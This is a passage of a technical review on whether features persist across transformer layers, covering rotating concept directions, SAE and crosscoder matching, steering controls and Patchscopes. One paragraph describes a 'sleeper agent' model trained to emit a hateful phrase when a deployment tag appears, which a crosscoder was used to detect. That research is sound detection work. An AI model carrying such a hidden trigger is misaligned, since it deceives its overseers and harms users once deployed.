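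Raising R² from 0.76 to 0.93 roughly halves the angle between the predicted and actual directions. If one vector of length 1 is used to predict another at an angle θ, the squared error is 2 − 2cos θ, so R² measured against the squared length is 2cos θ − 1. An angle of 29 degrees gives 0.75, close to Oskin's 0.76. On the same reading, an R² of 0.93 means that the shared rotation explains much of the turn, but a typical concept still ends up about 15 degrees from where the rotation would put it.

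Results from larger models also suggest that concept directions mostly turn together. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) built steering directions for risk-taking in four models. A direction's cosine with its own version in another layer was about 0.5 two layers away and close to that of random vectors eight layers away. The pattern of similarities between different directions persisted at every depth, as it would if they all turned together. The exception was a direction built from personas, which kept a cosine of 0.4–0.5 with itself across 14–16 layers. A rotation of the whole stream would have turned that direction too, unless it lay in a part of the space that the rotation did not affect.

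### A concept can turn further than the frame

Oskin uses each layer's linear response to explain the shared turn. If w is what the layer adds and Ah is the best linear prediction of w from the state h, then the next state is approximately (I + A)h. An invertible matrix can be factored into a stretch and an orthogonal matrix. For I + A, the orthogonal factor is a rotation, and it describes how the shared frame turns.

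In the original two-coordinate network, I + A is the layer's Jacobian from earlier, with rows (1, 0) and (0.55, 1), and it turns the concept by 29 degrees. For a 2 × 2 matrix like this one, the rotation angle φ satisfies

tan φ = (0.55 − 0) / (1 + 1) = 0.275,

which gives about 15 degrees. The stretch supplies the other 13 or so degrees of the concept's turn (the total is 28.8 before rounding). A feature along (0, 1) doesn't turn at all. The frame's 15 degrees is the best single rotation for the whole plane, and neither of these two features turns by that amount.

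If the layer also subtracted 0.55 times the second coordinate from the first, it would send (0, 1) to (−0.55, 1). Both features would then turn by 29 degrees and stay perpendicular, so the frame would turn by the full 29 degrees. A shared rotation requires features to change in this coordinated way, and adding something correlated to one of them doesn't produce it.

Real layers seem to turn the frame without a special mechanism. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which on its own would stretch the space without turning it, and an antisymmetric part, which turns it. In Oskin's models, the antisymmetric part's share was 0.675–0.687, close to the 0.706 of a random matrix. A layer will therefore tend to turn the frame unless training makes its response unusually symmetric.

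But the fitted A describes which changes occur together in ordinary text, and editing the state directly could have a different effect. Yan and colleagues need Gaussian states to show that regression and the average Jacobian agree. On real states, Oskin found a cosine of only 0.44 between the two matrices, compared with 0.98 on artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance. So a good fit to the states is weak evidence that a later direction depends on an earlier one. In the two-coordinate example, the same A fits both the original network and the variant.

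### Why the answer still arrives by addition

Oskin found that the best rotation explained only 0.38 of the change in the whole state over the last few layers, from 8 to 11. By his measure, 64% of the final state was new content that no rotation of the earlier state could supply. This is compatible with a rotation predicting concept directions at an R² of 0.93, because that figure is for concepts already present, across a single layer, while the 0.38 also includes everything added over several layers.

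The growth of the stream accounts for most of the difference. Its length increased by a factor of 1.74 over these layers. A rotation can't change length, so even if it carried every old feature perfectly, the rotated state would make up only 1/1.74², or 33%, of the new squared length. New content perpendicular to the rotated state would make up the other 67%, close to the 64% that Oskin measured.

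The model's final prediction is part of this new content. Under the logit lens, it typically became the top-ranked token around layer 9 and stayed there, though for 39% of tokens this didn't happen until the last layer. Attention's output stayed 75–96 degrees away from the final prediction throughout. The MLPs' output was also nearly perpendicular to it at first, but came within about 55 degrees by the end, and the last MLP alone supplied about a third of the predicted token's score. So late MLPs add the prediction separately, rather than the network turning an old concept until it points at the right token. The concepts turn among directions that barely affect the output.

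Oskin argues that keeping intermediate content away from the unembedding's directions is useful. Attention averages vectors from several positions, and if those vectors contained predictions, averaging would blur the predictions together. To test this, he turned the vectors that attention averages by 10 degrees towards the unembedding's directions, which raised the loss 64 times as much as a random turn of the same size. When each position kept its own turned vector instead of an average, the ratio was only 1.05. This is good evidence about attention, but MLPs don't average over positions, and their early output is just as far from the prediction. Oskin explains that MLPs write in the directions that already hold the content they use.

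Oskin trained six models so that their internal state pointed toward the answer at every layer, and they performed nearly as well as usual. But their first layers effectively used only about 14 dimensions, down from 25, and their attention and MLP outputs became enormous and almost cancelled out. A feature for the next token can therefore keep nearly the same direction at all depths, although ordinary training didn't produce that here.

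### Different frames in different training runs

A network's concept frame also varies between training runs. When Oskin aligned two models by their unembeddings, their concept frames were 89.7 degrees apart on average, compared with 91.4 degrees for random frames. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports similar results for nine runs of the smallest Pythia model. SAEs trained on one run failed on the others, but after a single fitted rotation they explained 85–99% of the variance. The match between firing patterns improved less, from 0.01–0.07 to 0.25–0.44, so the runs weren't simply rotated copies of one another.

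The freedom to choose a frame doesn't explain why directions turn within a network, because every layer has to use the same frame, as *ARO* (2026) also points out.

Oskin got around this by inserting a fixed 90-degree rotation into the stream halfway up the network. He trained these models with a penalty that kept the first half away from the unembedding's directions and pushed the second half towards them. Across 25 runs with 13 different rotations, performance was about normal. The rotation resembles nostalgebraist's imaginary GPT-2 because it moves every feature to a new direction and leaves nothing along the old one. The ordinary turning also continued, at 28.7 degrees per layer in the first half, compared with 29.0 in the unmodified models.

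Only five of the nine unmodified models he trained with identical settings were usable, and his averages cover only those five. One of the failures had nearly all its early activity along a single direction, while another spread its activity over far more dimensions than usual. With the penalty but no inserted rotation, two of eight runs succeeded. Inserting a rotation that mixed all the coordinates raised this to seven of eight, and with one that only swapped coordinates and flipped signs, all nine runs succeeded. The 29-degree figure comes from a few successful runs of one small architecture, and directions may turn by a different amount in larger models.

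### Relocation or added content

A small turn at each layer can add up to a large one. Suppose a direction turns by 29 degrees nine times, each time into a dimension it hasn't used before. Its cosine with the starting direction is then

(cos 29°)⁹ ≈ 0.30.

This is close to Henry's 0.285, but it is only an illustration because his zones vary in width and most of his models are much larger than Oskin's. If all nine turns were in one plane, they would total 261 degrees and give an absolute cosine of 0.16.

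Layers could produce such a chain without removing anything. If the old vector stays intact, a perpendicular addition that turns the total by 29 degrees also makes it 1/cos 29°, or 1.14, times as long. After nine layers, the concept's signal would be 3.3 times as long as it was originally. That is plausible in a stream that grew by a factor of 1.74 over just the last few layers of Oskin's models. It also requires much less growth than the earlier chain in one plane, where three turns required a second coordinate of 19.

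A cosine can't distinguish this from relocation because it ignores length. Let d be the difference m₊ − m₋ at the start of a zone and d′ the difference at the end. The share of the old component that remains is the projection ratio

d′·d / ‖d‖² = cos θ × ‖d′‖ / ‖d‖.

With a cosine of 0.285, the difference vector's component along the old direction is fully intact if the vector became 3.5 times as long. If the vector's length stayed the same, that component has shrunk by more than 70%. Henry had to calculate these lengths to get his separation scores, so he could check how much of the component remains without running the models again, as long as he kept the signs of the cosines.

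The estimated direction of a concept can also turn because something correlated with the concept disappears. In the stories used by Scherbakov and colleagues, "sorry" was common where someone admitted an error and absent where someone hid one. A difference of means can pick up such words along with the concept. The researchers found that MLPs in the middle layers suppress the directions of these words more than those of whole concepts. As an illustration, suppose the first coordinate represents the concept and the second represents the word. Removing the word would move the estimate from (1, 0.55) to (1, 0), a turn of 29 degrees, even though the concept's own direction stayed the same.

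The table lists what different observations would show.

| Observation | What it shows | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The refitted direction turns | Relocation, added content or removed content | Henry; the risk-taking directions |
| The old component remains and a new one appears | Added content | The two-coordinate example; not tested by Henry |
| One rotation, fitted without the concepts, predicts where they go | A shared change of coordinates, though parts of the old components may remain | Oskin's 29-degree turns |
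| The old component vanishes, and the new one depends on it | Relocation | Oskin's inserted 90-degree rotation |
| The old component vanishes, but the new one appears even without it | A separate computation | Not tested here |

Henry's results are therefore strong evidence against using a direction measured at one layer unchanged throughout a network, but they don't show that features move. Oskin's shared rotation makes it more likely that they do. If directions changed because the network added separate evidence for each concept, there would be no obvious reason for dozens of them to follow a rotation fitted without those concepts. Oskin's late answers, however, are a clear case of added content.

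Another easy test would be to change the type of probe. In the two-coordinate example, the difference of means turned when the layer only copied an existing signal, but the direction found by linear discriminant analysis didn't. Henry fitted both kinds of probe in six models but compared only how accurately they classified texts at a given layer. If the discriminant directions turned much less with depth than the differences of means, much of the measured turn would come from correlated content that adds no new evidence about the concept.

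## Do learned dictionaries find real features across layers?

Henry and Oskin chose their concepts before they measured any directions, whereas the latents in a learned dictionary are determined by training. A sceptic can therefore argue that latents are products of the training method, and that they match across layers only when separate training runs happen to divide up the activations in similar ways. On this view, neither a match nor a failure to match would show what the network itself carries from one layer to the next.

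The sceptic's best evidence comes from a single layer, where nothing can have drifted.

### Two dictionaries for one layer

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose paired the two SAEs' latents one to one, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

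Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some latents without a counterpart are easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test. The latent it was paired with in another SAE fired on characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. A larger share of latents matched across seeds in older SAEs with an L1 penalty, and a smaller share matched in larger dictionaries.

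Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, an SAE preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did, but only 2% of its latents strictly matched latents in the reference. After 50 million tokens, 29% did. They prove that the dictionaries would converge with enough data if the training objective had a single best dictionary, training reliably found it, and some milder conditions held. SAEs trained with different random seeds disagree, which suggests that at least one of the first two conditions fails in practice. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss function's many local optima.

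Any comparison between layers needs this same-layer baseline. Suppose 90% of features persist unchanged to the next layer, and two independently trained dictionaries find the same latent for a persisting feature 42% of the time. A researcher will then find matches for only 38% of latents. Of the 62% without a match, 84% represent features that are still there. The 42% comes from one small model and will vary, but with any baseline well below 100%, a missing match doesn't show that a feature ended.

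Successful matches can also be misleading. SAE Match used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs, and found partners for many latents in the later layers of Gemma 2 2B. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that made Gemma Scope that all of its SAEs started from the same random seed, and they think the positive results probably depend on this. For example, SAEs of the same size at layers 10 and 11 would have started with identical weights, which may have led them to similar solutions. The matches could still be real, since each SAE had to fit its own layer and closely matched latents often had the same meaning, but independent seeds would probably have produced fewer matches.

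### Latents that split and combine

The random seed is only one source of disagreement. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues examined the effect of dictionary size in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set.

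To test whether SAEs learn a complete set of features, Leask and colleagues took latents from a larger SAE and inserted them into a smaller one trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Latents whose cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve its reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the nearest latents in an SAE half that size had cosine similarities of about 0.3 with it. Latents above the threshold tended to make reconstruction worse because the combined dictionary represented the same information twice.

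A second SAE, trained on the decoder directions of the first, tests whether the first SAE's latents can be split into smaller parts. This "meta-SAE" approximated each of 49,152 directions using about four of its 2,304 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so although the parts are real components of many latents, they leave out much of what makes each one distinct.

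Sparsity helps to explain why a single latent can combine several features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine latents, one for each combination, uses only one. The larger dictionary is sparser even though it contains no new information.

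Such combinations could create false events between layers. If the SAE at layer 10 has latents for "blue" and "square", and the SAE at layer 11 has one for "blue square", a diagram will show two features merging into a new one, though the network may only have passed both on. If the two original directions are perpendicular and equally strong, the combined direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each, just above a threshold of 0.7. A one-to-one rule would match it with one of them and leave the other without a successor.

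Better matching may fix some of these errors. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) represents each latent by the hidden states on which it fires, weighted by activation strength, instead of by its decoder direction. The method projects these sets of states into a shared space and measures the distance between them. It also groups similar latents into supernodes, which could reunite a feature that training had split across several latents. But it can only match latents that training produced, so it can't recover a feature that one of the dictionaries missed.

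### Where a crosscoder latent reads

A crosscoder avoids matching altogether, because each latent covers several layers from the start. Demou and colleagues tested whether such latents really depend on several layers, using crosscoders trained on eight middle layers of four language models. They defined two scores. The first, norm coherence, measures how evenly latent i writes:

Σ_l ‖d_{l,i}‖ / max_l ‖d_{l,i}‖,

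where d_{l,i} is its decoder vector at layer l. The score is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and 8 if it writes equally to all eight.

The second score, functional coherence, concerns what the latent reads. The researchers replace one layer's input to the crosscoder with zeros, leave the other seven alone, and measure the relative change in the latent's activation:

S_{l,i} = E[ |z_i − z_i(without layer l)| / (z_i + ε) ],

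where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Functional coherence is then Σ_l S_{l,i} / max_l S_{l,i}, which again runs from 1 to 8. For example, if blanking layer 12 lowers a latent's activation by 80%, and blanking any other layer lowers it by 10%, the score is (0.8 + 0.7)/0.8, or about 1.9.

In Pythia 410M, standard crosscoder latents averaged above 7 on norm coherence but only about 2 on functional coherence.

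Real activations usually have a non-zero mean, so zeros are an unnatural input, and part of the measured change may be a response to the missing mean. The formula also gives enormous weight to any token where blanking a layer switches the latent on, unless the average includes only tokens where the latent was already active. Even so, the gap between 7 and 2 is large enough to show that decoder norms are a poor guide to what a latent reads.

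Demou and colleagues attribute the gap to two properties of standard crosscoders. Each layer has its own independent weights, and the loss doesn't penalise a latent for relying on one layer. Their alternative, the fmxcoder, changes both. In its simpler version, the encoder weight from coordinate j of the stream at layer l to latent i is

E_{j,i,l} = Σ_r W_{j,r} U_{i,r} V_{l,r}.

In this low-rank factorisation, each term combines a direction in the stream, a weight for every latent, and a pattern over the layers. All latents build their weights from the same set of terms, so an update for one layer affects the others. The main experiments use a more flexible factorisation with the same purpose. Both versions have about as many parameters as a standard crosscoder, so a smaller dictionary can't explain the results.

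The second change is layer masking, which blanks each layer's input with a probability of 5% during training. The fmxcoder still has to rebuild all eight layers. About a third of tokens then have at least one layer missing, and a latent that reads only one layer fails whenever that layer is blank. Functional coherence roughly doubled to 4 with both changes, while factorisation alone had no such effect.

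Demou and colleagues compared the dictionaries on six text classification tasks, using the single latent that best separated the classes in each task. The table shows the average F1 scores in percent.

| Model | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder without masking | fmxcoder with masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
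| Pythia 1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Fmxcoders also had 25–50% less reconstruction error than standard crosscoders. They matched or beat separate SAEs on three of the models. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs did better, with an error of 1.58 compared with about 2.05 for fmxcoders.

Probing scores were highest without masking, when functional coherence was still about 2. Most of the improvement therefore came from sharing weights. Making latents read more layers lowered the scores by 5 to 9 points, which doesn't fit well with the idea that latents that read many layers are generally better concept detectors.

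Other evidence in the paper supports that idea. In the masked fmxcoder for Gemma 2 2B, latents with high functional coherence included one for US states and cities (6.9) and one for verbs of advocacy (7.1), while detectors for digits and closing brackets scored 1.0. GPT-4o-mini judged 3 to 13 times as many latents to be semantic in masked fmxcoders as in standard crosscoders. But that comparison left out the unmasked version, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from masking and how much from factorisation. Demou and colleagues also warn that GPT-4o-mini's judgements aren't always reliable. Their main results come from one training run per model and variant, and they didn't test a network's full depth.

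### What low functional coherence means

Demou and colleagues treat low functional coherence as a sign that crosscoders fail to learn cross-layer features. But a latent can detect a persistent feature by reading a single layer. Suppose a feature contributes the same vector at all eight layers, and other features interfere with it in the same way at each. A latent that reads only the third layer gets exactly as good a signal as one that averages all eight. Both can rebuild the feature at every layer, so the reconstruction loss is the same. The first latent has a functional coherence of 1 and the second has 8, although they describe the same network.

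In a residual stream, addition carries most of the interference forward along with the feature, so reading a second layer may help very little. If the interference were independent at each layer, averaging the eight layers would cut its variance to an eighth, and training would favor using them all. Masking makes the redundancy between layers useful to the dictionary. With masking, the score for Pythia 410M rose from 2 to 4, although the model itself did not change.

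Functional coherence therefore shows which layers a latent reads from, but not which layers contain the feature. A high score also doesn't show that the latent follows one feature across layers. In the earlier collection where every French text is a recipe, a latent could read "French" at one layer and "recipe" at another and still score well. A more direct test of whether the feature is present would be to fit a separate readout at each layer and check how well that layer alone predicts the latent's activation.

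### Training one layer's code to predict the next

Researchers can train dictionaries to correspond across layers instead of looking for correspondences afterwards. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) trained a dictionary for each layer so that its active latents predict which latents will be active at the next layer, and how strongly.

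Training has two phases. In the first, layer l's dictionary uses 64 active latents to predict the next layer's stream, ĥ_{l+1}. In the second, it may use only 32. The next layer's encoder, which is now frozen, converts both the predicted stream and the true one into sparse codes, and training minimises

‖ẑ_{l+1} − z_{l+1}‖².

The second phase starts at the last layer, whose dictionary has to match the model's output distribution, and works backwards. Each dictionary therefore learns to predict a code that already exists.

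Kaneko and colleagues multiply one layer's decoder weights by the next layer's encoder weights to see which latents correspond. The product gives the coupling between each latent and every possible successor in the next layer. The top-5 ratio is the share of a latent's total coupling, ignoring signs, that goes to its five strongest successors. R² measures how well one layer's encoder readings, taken before the dictionary selects the active latents, predict the next layer's on new text.

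In GPT-2 Large, the new method had a top-5 ratio of 0.545, compared with 0.374 for crosscoders and 0.231 for ordinary SAEs. Its R² was 0.600, compared with 0.424 and 0.313. The results were similar across eight models with up to about 2 billion parameters.

Kaneko and colleagues warn that these measures partly overlap with the training objective, so high scores alone don't show that the latents are meaningful. Their control experiments illustrate the problem.

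| Control | What changes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | The current stream serves as the prediction of the next one | R² of 0.323, against 0.587 for the full method |
| Direct map | A free matrix connects the two codes without passing through the stream | Top-5 ratio of 0.766, but R² of only 0.309 |
| Dense target | The second phase predicts the stream instead of the code | Top-5 ratio of 0.314, against 0.545 |

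The first two rows are averages over the eight models, and the third is for GPT-2 Large. The identity control shows how much predictability comes from the stream changing slowly. Ordinary SAEs average an R² of about 0.31 across the same models, no better than this control. The full method scores well above the control, so the slow change of the stream can't explain the result.

The other two rows support the sceptical view. The direct map had the most concentrated couplings but predicted the next layer's readings no better than the identity control. The dense-target control described GPT-2 Large about as well as the full method, leaving 13.7% of the next state's variance unexplained, compared with 14.2% for the full method. Two dictionaries can therefore describe the same network almost equally well but give very different impressions of how neatly its features continue from one layer to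 the next.

Because of the overlap, Kaneko and colleagues rely mainly on interventions. They steered models towards positive or negative sentiment and towards truthful answers, adjusting the strength so that every method changed the output distribution by the same amount (KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token). Their method had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and beat every alternative by a statistically significant margin in 12. They also removed the most active latents at each layer in turn, which increased the output's KL divergence from the original model by 0.216 on average, compared with 0.185 for the best alternative, SAEs trained to preserve the model's output.

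These experiments show that the latents affect the model. They are weaker evidence about whether a feature stays the same across layers, because the steering edits latents at every layer, and neither the steering nor the removals use the list that matches latents to their successors. The method could find useful latents at each layer and still link them wrongly.

Chains of latents traced from layer to layer address the sceptic's doubt more directly. In GPT-2 Large, a latent for positive evaluations, which fired on phrases such as "excellent performance", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A latent for speech split into one for content and one for attribution, while a latent for local syntax gradually lost its successor. In a small test on 50 pairs, one language model described the latents and another judged whether each latent and its strongest successor stood for the same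 concept. It judged that they did in 72% of pairs, compared with 48% for the best alternative and 2% for random pairs. If each step had an independent 28% chance of changing the concept, only 37% of chains would keep it for three steps. The next step is to check whether dictionaries trained from other seeds give the same chains.

### A comparison with a known answer

When a crosscoder compares two models, a latent that seems to belong to only one of them may be an artefact, as may a latent that seems to exist at only one layer. Minder and colleagues found that the sparsity penalty had created most of the latents that seemed specific to a chat model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared two smaller Claude models and found that latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many of these exclusive latents responded to unrelated things.

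They traced this to competition for a limited number of latents. To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for shared features, gave each of these the same decoder direction in both models, and reduced its penalty to 10–20% of the usual level. The remaining exclusive latents then fired less often and were easier to interpret.

The researchers also applied the fix to a pair of models whose main difference they already knew. One was a "sleeper agent", trained to repeat a hateful phrase when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to this behaviour. So this kind of dictionary can find a real difference, even though it produces artefacts with other settings.

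We rarely know which features really stay the same across layers, so it is hard to check what a learned dictionary finds. Oskin's models, which have a 90-degree rotation inserted halfway up, could provide a known answer. A good crosscoder trained across the rotation should find latents that keep their firing patterns while their decoder directions turn by about 90 degrees. If it finds separate latents before and after the rotation instead, that is an error in the dictionary.

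### What survives a change of seed

The disagreement between seeds is less serious than the headline percentages suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. They counted a latent as recurring in another SAE if one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the latent's own. This rule is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, which also compares encoders. The average latent recurred in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (recurring in at least 95% of runs), and 10% were unstable (recurring in 5% or fewer).

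The unstable latents mattered much less. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them to compensate. Removing them still harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction less than removing stable latents did. Many unstable latents responded to surface details such as word fragments.

Although the individual directions of unstable latents didn't recur across seeds, together they covered much the same lower-dimensional part of the space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by creating 100 true features and placing 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but each latent for the crowded plane recurred in only about a quarter of runs, because different seeds divided the plane in different ways. For such features, it may make more sense to ask whether the plane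 persists to the next layer than to follow individual latents. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

They also trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of these latents could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Recurrence across seeds therefore reflects something about the trained network that good descriptions can miss. It doesn't prove that a latent is one of the network's own units, since SAEs trained from different seeds might all learn the same combined latent for "blue square". L1 SAEs had almost no unstable latents in this study, but they explained less of the variance than the less stable TopK SAEs at similar sparsity.

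Restricting cross-layer comparisons to stable latents makes missing matches more informative. If 90% of features persist, as before, but the latents recur 95% of the time, 14.5% have no match at the next layer. Only 4.5 percentage points of these are false alarms, so false alarms make up 31% of missing matches instead of 84%. In GPT-2, matches between neighbouring layers occurred mostly among stable latents, and the share of stable latents rose with depth. Stability also generally rose with depth in Gemma 2. Matching may therefore look better in later layers partly because their dictionaries are more reproducible, even if features there don't last longer.

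The sceptic has shown that we can't use a single dictionary per layer to determine where a feature starts or ends, or how many features a layer contains. But the results of the random-network control and the large effects of removing stable latents are evidence against the stronger claim that latents are arbitrary. We need tests beyond the dictionary to determine whether a particular match across layers is real.

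Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, developed such a test for image models. Li removed a latent, separately removed its match from an SAE trained with another seed, and compared the two changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the changes was at most 25% of the squared size of the first change. In three settings, 12% to 70% of matched pairs passed. No pairs passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when Li shuffled the matches.

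Similar decoder directions weren't enough to pass the test, because two latents can write in the same direction on different inputs. When Li kept every decoder direction but moved the encoders to different latents, each pair still had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed. If two latents write in identical directions with equal overall strength, the cosine between their activations has to be at least 0.875 for their contributions at that layer to differ by no more than 25%.

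The same idea could apply to different layers if the comparison happens at a later point that both affect. In the original two-coordinate network, removing (1, 0) before the layer and removing (1, 0.55) after it both leave (0, 0), so the match passes with no error. In the variant, the early removal leaves (0, 0.55) and the late one leaves (0, 0). The error is 30%, so the match narrowly fails. If we measure the error relative to the late removal's effect instead, it is 23% and the match passes, so a cross-layer version would need a stricter bound or a check in both directions.

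## Can one layer use what another layer wrote?

Two latents can match closely without having the same effect on the network. To test whether they do, researchers have to intervene by putting a vector from one layer into another and observing how it affects the rest of the network. They can overwrite a whole state with one from a different layer, which is called a transplant, or add a single direction, which is called steering. If a French direction from layer 20 also makes the model write French when added at layer 10, the network can use it there, regardless of its angle to layer 10's own French direction.

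Some experiments from earlier sections come close to this test. But the "spider" and "ant" swaps in the Claude models used each layer's own directions, and swapping two whole layers doesn't isolate any one feature.

### Controls

Adding any large enough vector to a model's activations changes its output, so a steering effect should be compared with a baseline. The usual baseline, a random direction of the same length, is easy to beat, as Henry's ablations showed. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), which steers four models towards seven behaviours, adds two harder baselines. One uses the same pairs of examples as the real vector but reverses each pair with probability one half, so the pairs no longer point consistently towards the behaviour. The other scales random directions until they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. *When Is a Steerable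 Concept Representation Real?* (2026) also requires a control concept. For example, a Paris direction should make Paris more likely relative to Tokyo, and a Tokyo direction should do the reverse.

Scale matters too. Because the stream grows, a fixed coefficient is a different intervention at each layer, as *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) points out. A common remedy is to add the same fraction η of the state everywhere:

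h′ = h + η r_l v̂,

where v̂ is the unit direction and r_l is the average length of the states at layer l. *How Far Can You Steer?* sets η to 0.20 when comparing depths. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* instead scales each push by how much the states normally vary along the direction.

The two rules can give different results. Suppose the states at two layers both have an average length of 100, but their readings along the direction have a standard deviation of 2 at the first layer and 5 at the second. A push of 20 is 20% of the average length at both layers, but it is ten standard deviations at the first and four at the second. I would therefore try several strengths before concluding that a direction doesn't work at a layer.

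The last control is the native vector, the one measured at the layer where the researcher intervenes. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) score vectors moved between related models on a scale where 0 means no improvement over the unsteered model and 1 means as much improvement as the model's own vectors give. Vectors from Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.94 in the instruction-tuned version of that model, but vectors moved the other way scored 0.38. The same scale would suit transfers between layers.

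Without this comparison, a failed transfer is hard to interpret, because native vectors fail at many layers too. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used the logit lens to choose a layer for steering two small models from one named entity to another. Steering worked at the chosen layer but had no effect at the middle layer, the standard choice. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) found that the best layers differ a lot between concepts, so a test at one fixed layer can make a good direction look useless.

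### Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced a general method for transplants. They run the model on a source prompt and record the state h at layer l and position i. Then they run a different, target prompt, overwrite the state at layer l* and position i*, and let the model continue:

h̄(l*, i*) ← f(h(l, i)).

The function f can leave the state unchanged or translate it. The logit lens is the special case in which f changes nothing and l* is the last layer.

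In one experiment, researchers took GPT-J's state at the last token of a name, such as "United States", in an ordinary sentence. They put it in place of x in a prompt such as "The largest city in x" and checked whether "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens. With no translation, this method did significantly better than a trained linear probe on 6 of 12 kinds of fact and significantly worse on one. For company CEOs, it was right 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe.

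The comparison favours the transplant, because Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried every target layer and counted a success if any of them worked, while half of the probes had fewer than 40 examples to learn from. Still, the result shows that a state often stays usable outside its original sentence. Transplants did worst relative to probes when the state came from a late layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues attribute this to late states shifting towards the next token.

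As with the tuned lens, a success doesn't show that the state contained the answer, since later layers could look up the CEO from "Microsoft" alone. Ghandeharioun and colleagues claim only that the remaining computation can decode the information from the state. A success also doesn't show that the model used the information when it processed the original sentence, where the CEO may have been irrelevant.

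They also used transplants to repair reasoning. Vicuna 13B could name the company that created Visual Basic Script, and it could name Microsoft's CEO, but it often failed when a question combined the two steps. On 46 such questions, it was right 19.57% of the time, or 35.71% when told to think step by step. With transplants, it was right 50% of the time. In this example, the transplant moved the state from the end of "the company that created Visual Basic Script" to the token just before that phrase. Again, an answer counted as correct if any pair of layers produced it, and the researchers had to know where each question divided into its two steps. They present this as a proof of concept.

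### Sending late states back

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, used Patchscopes to study such two-step questions in models with up to 70 billion parameters. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", for example, the model must first find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono. They kept only questions that the model couldn't answer from half the wording alone.

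When LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, Lennon first became decodable at the word "Imagine" around layer 8 of 40, on average. Yoko Ono became decodable at the end of the question around layer 17. Biran and colleagues suspected that the model answers wrongly when it identifies Lennon too late, after the layers that store whom he married.

Researchers invented back-patching to test whether an earlier layer can use what a later layer wrote. They record the state at one layer, run the same question again, and use the recorded state to overwrite the state at an earlier layer in the same position. The model then processes the later state with layers it has already passed through. They tried this on questions that a model got wrong although it knew both facts separately. For 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the position, at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

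This bears on cross-layer identity because early layers never receive late states during ordinary training. If the early layers had only passed the state along, later layers would have received much the same state as before and probably repeated the mistake. So at least some early layers seem able to use a format that late layers write.

The size of the effect is less certain, because a 40-layer model has 780 possible pairs of layers. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of producing the right answer by accident, at least one would do so for 54% of questions. Real pairs aren't independent, though, and at the end of the question, the successful patches mostly moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one, which fits the proposed explanation better than luck. A good control would patch in states from unrelated questions over the same 780 pairs. Biran and colleagues note that back-patching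 isn't a practical way to answer questions, since nobody knows the right pair in advance.

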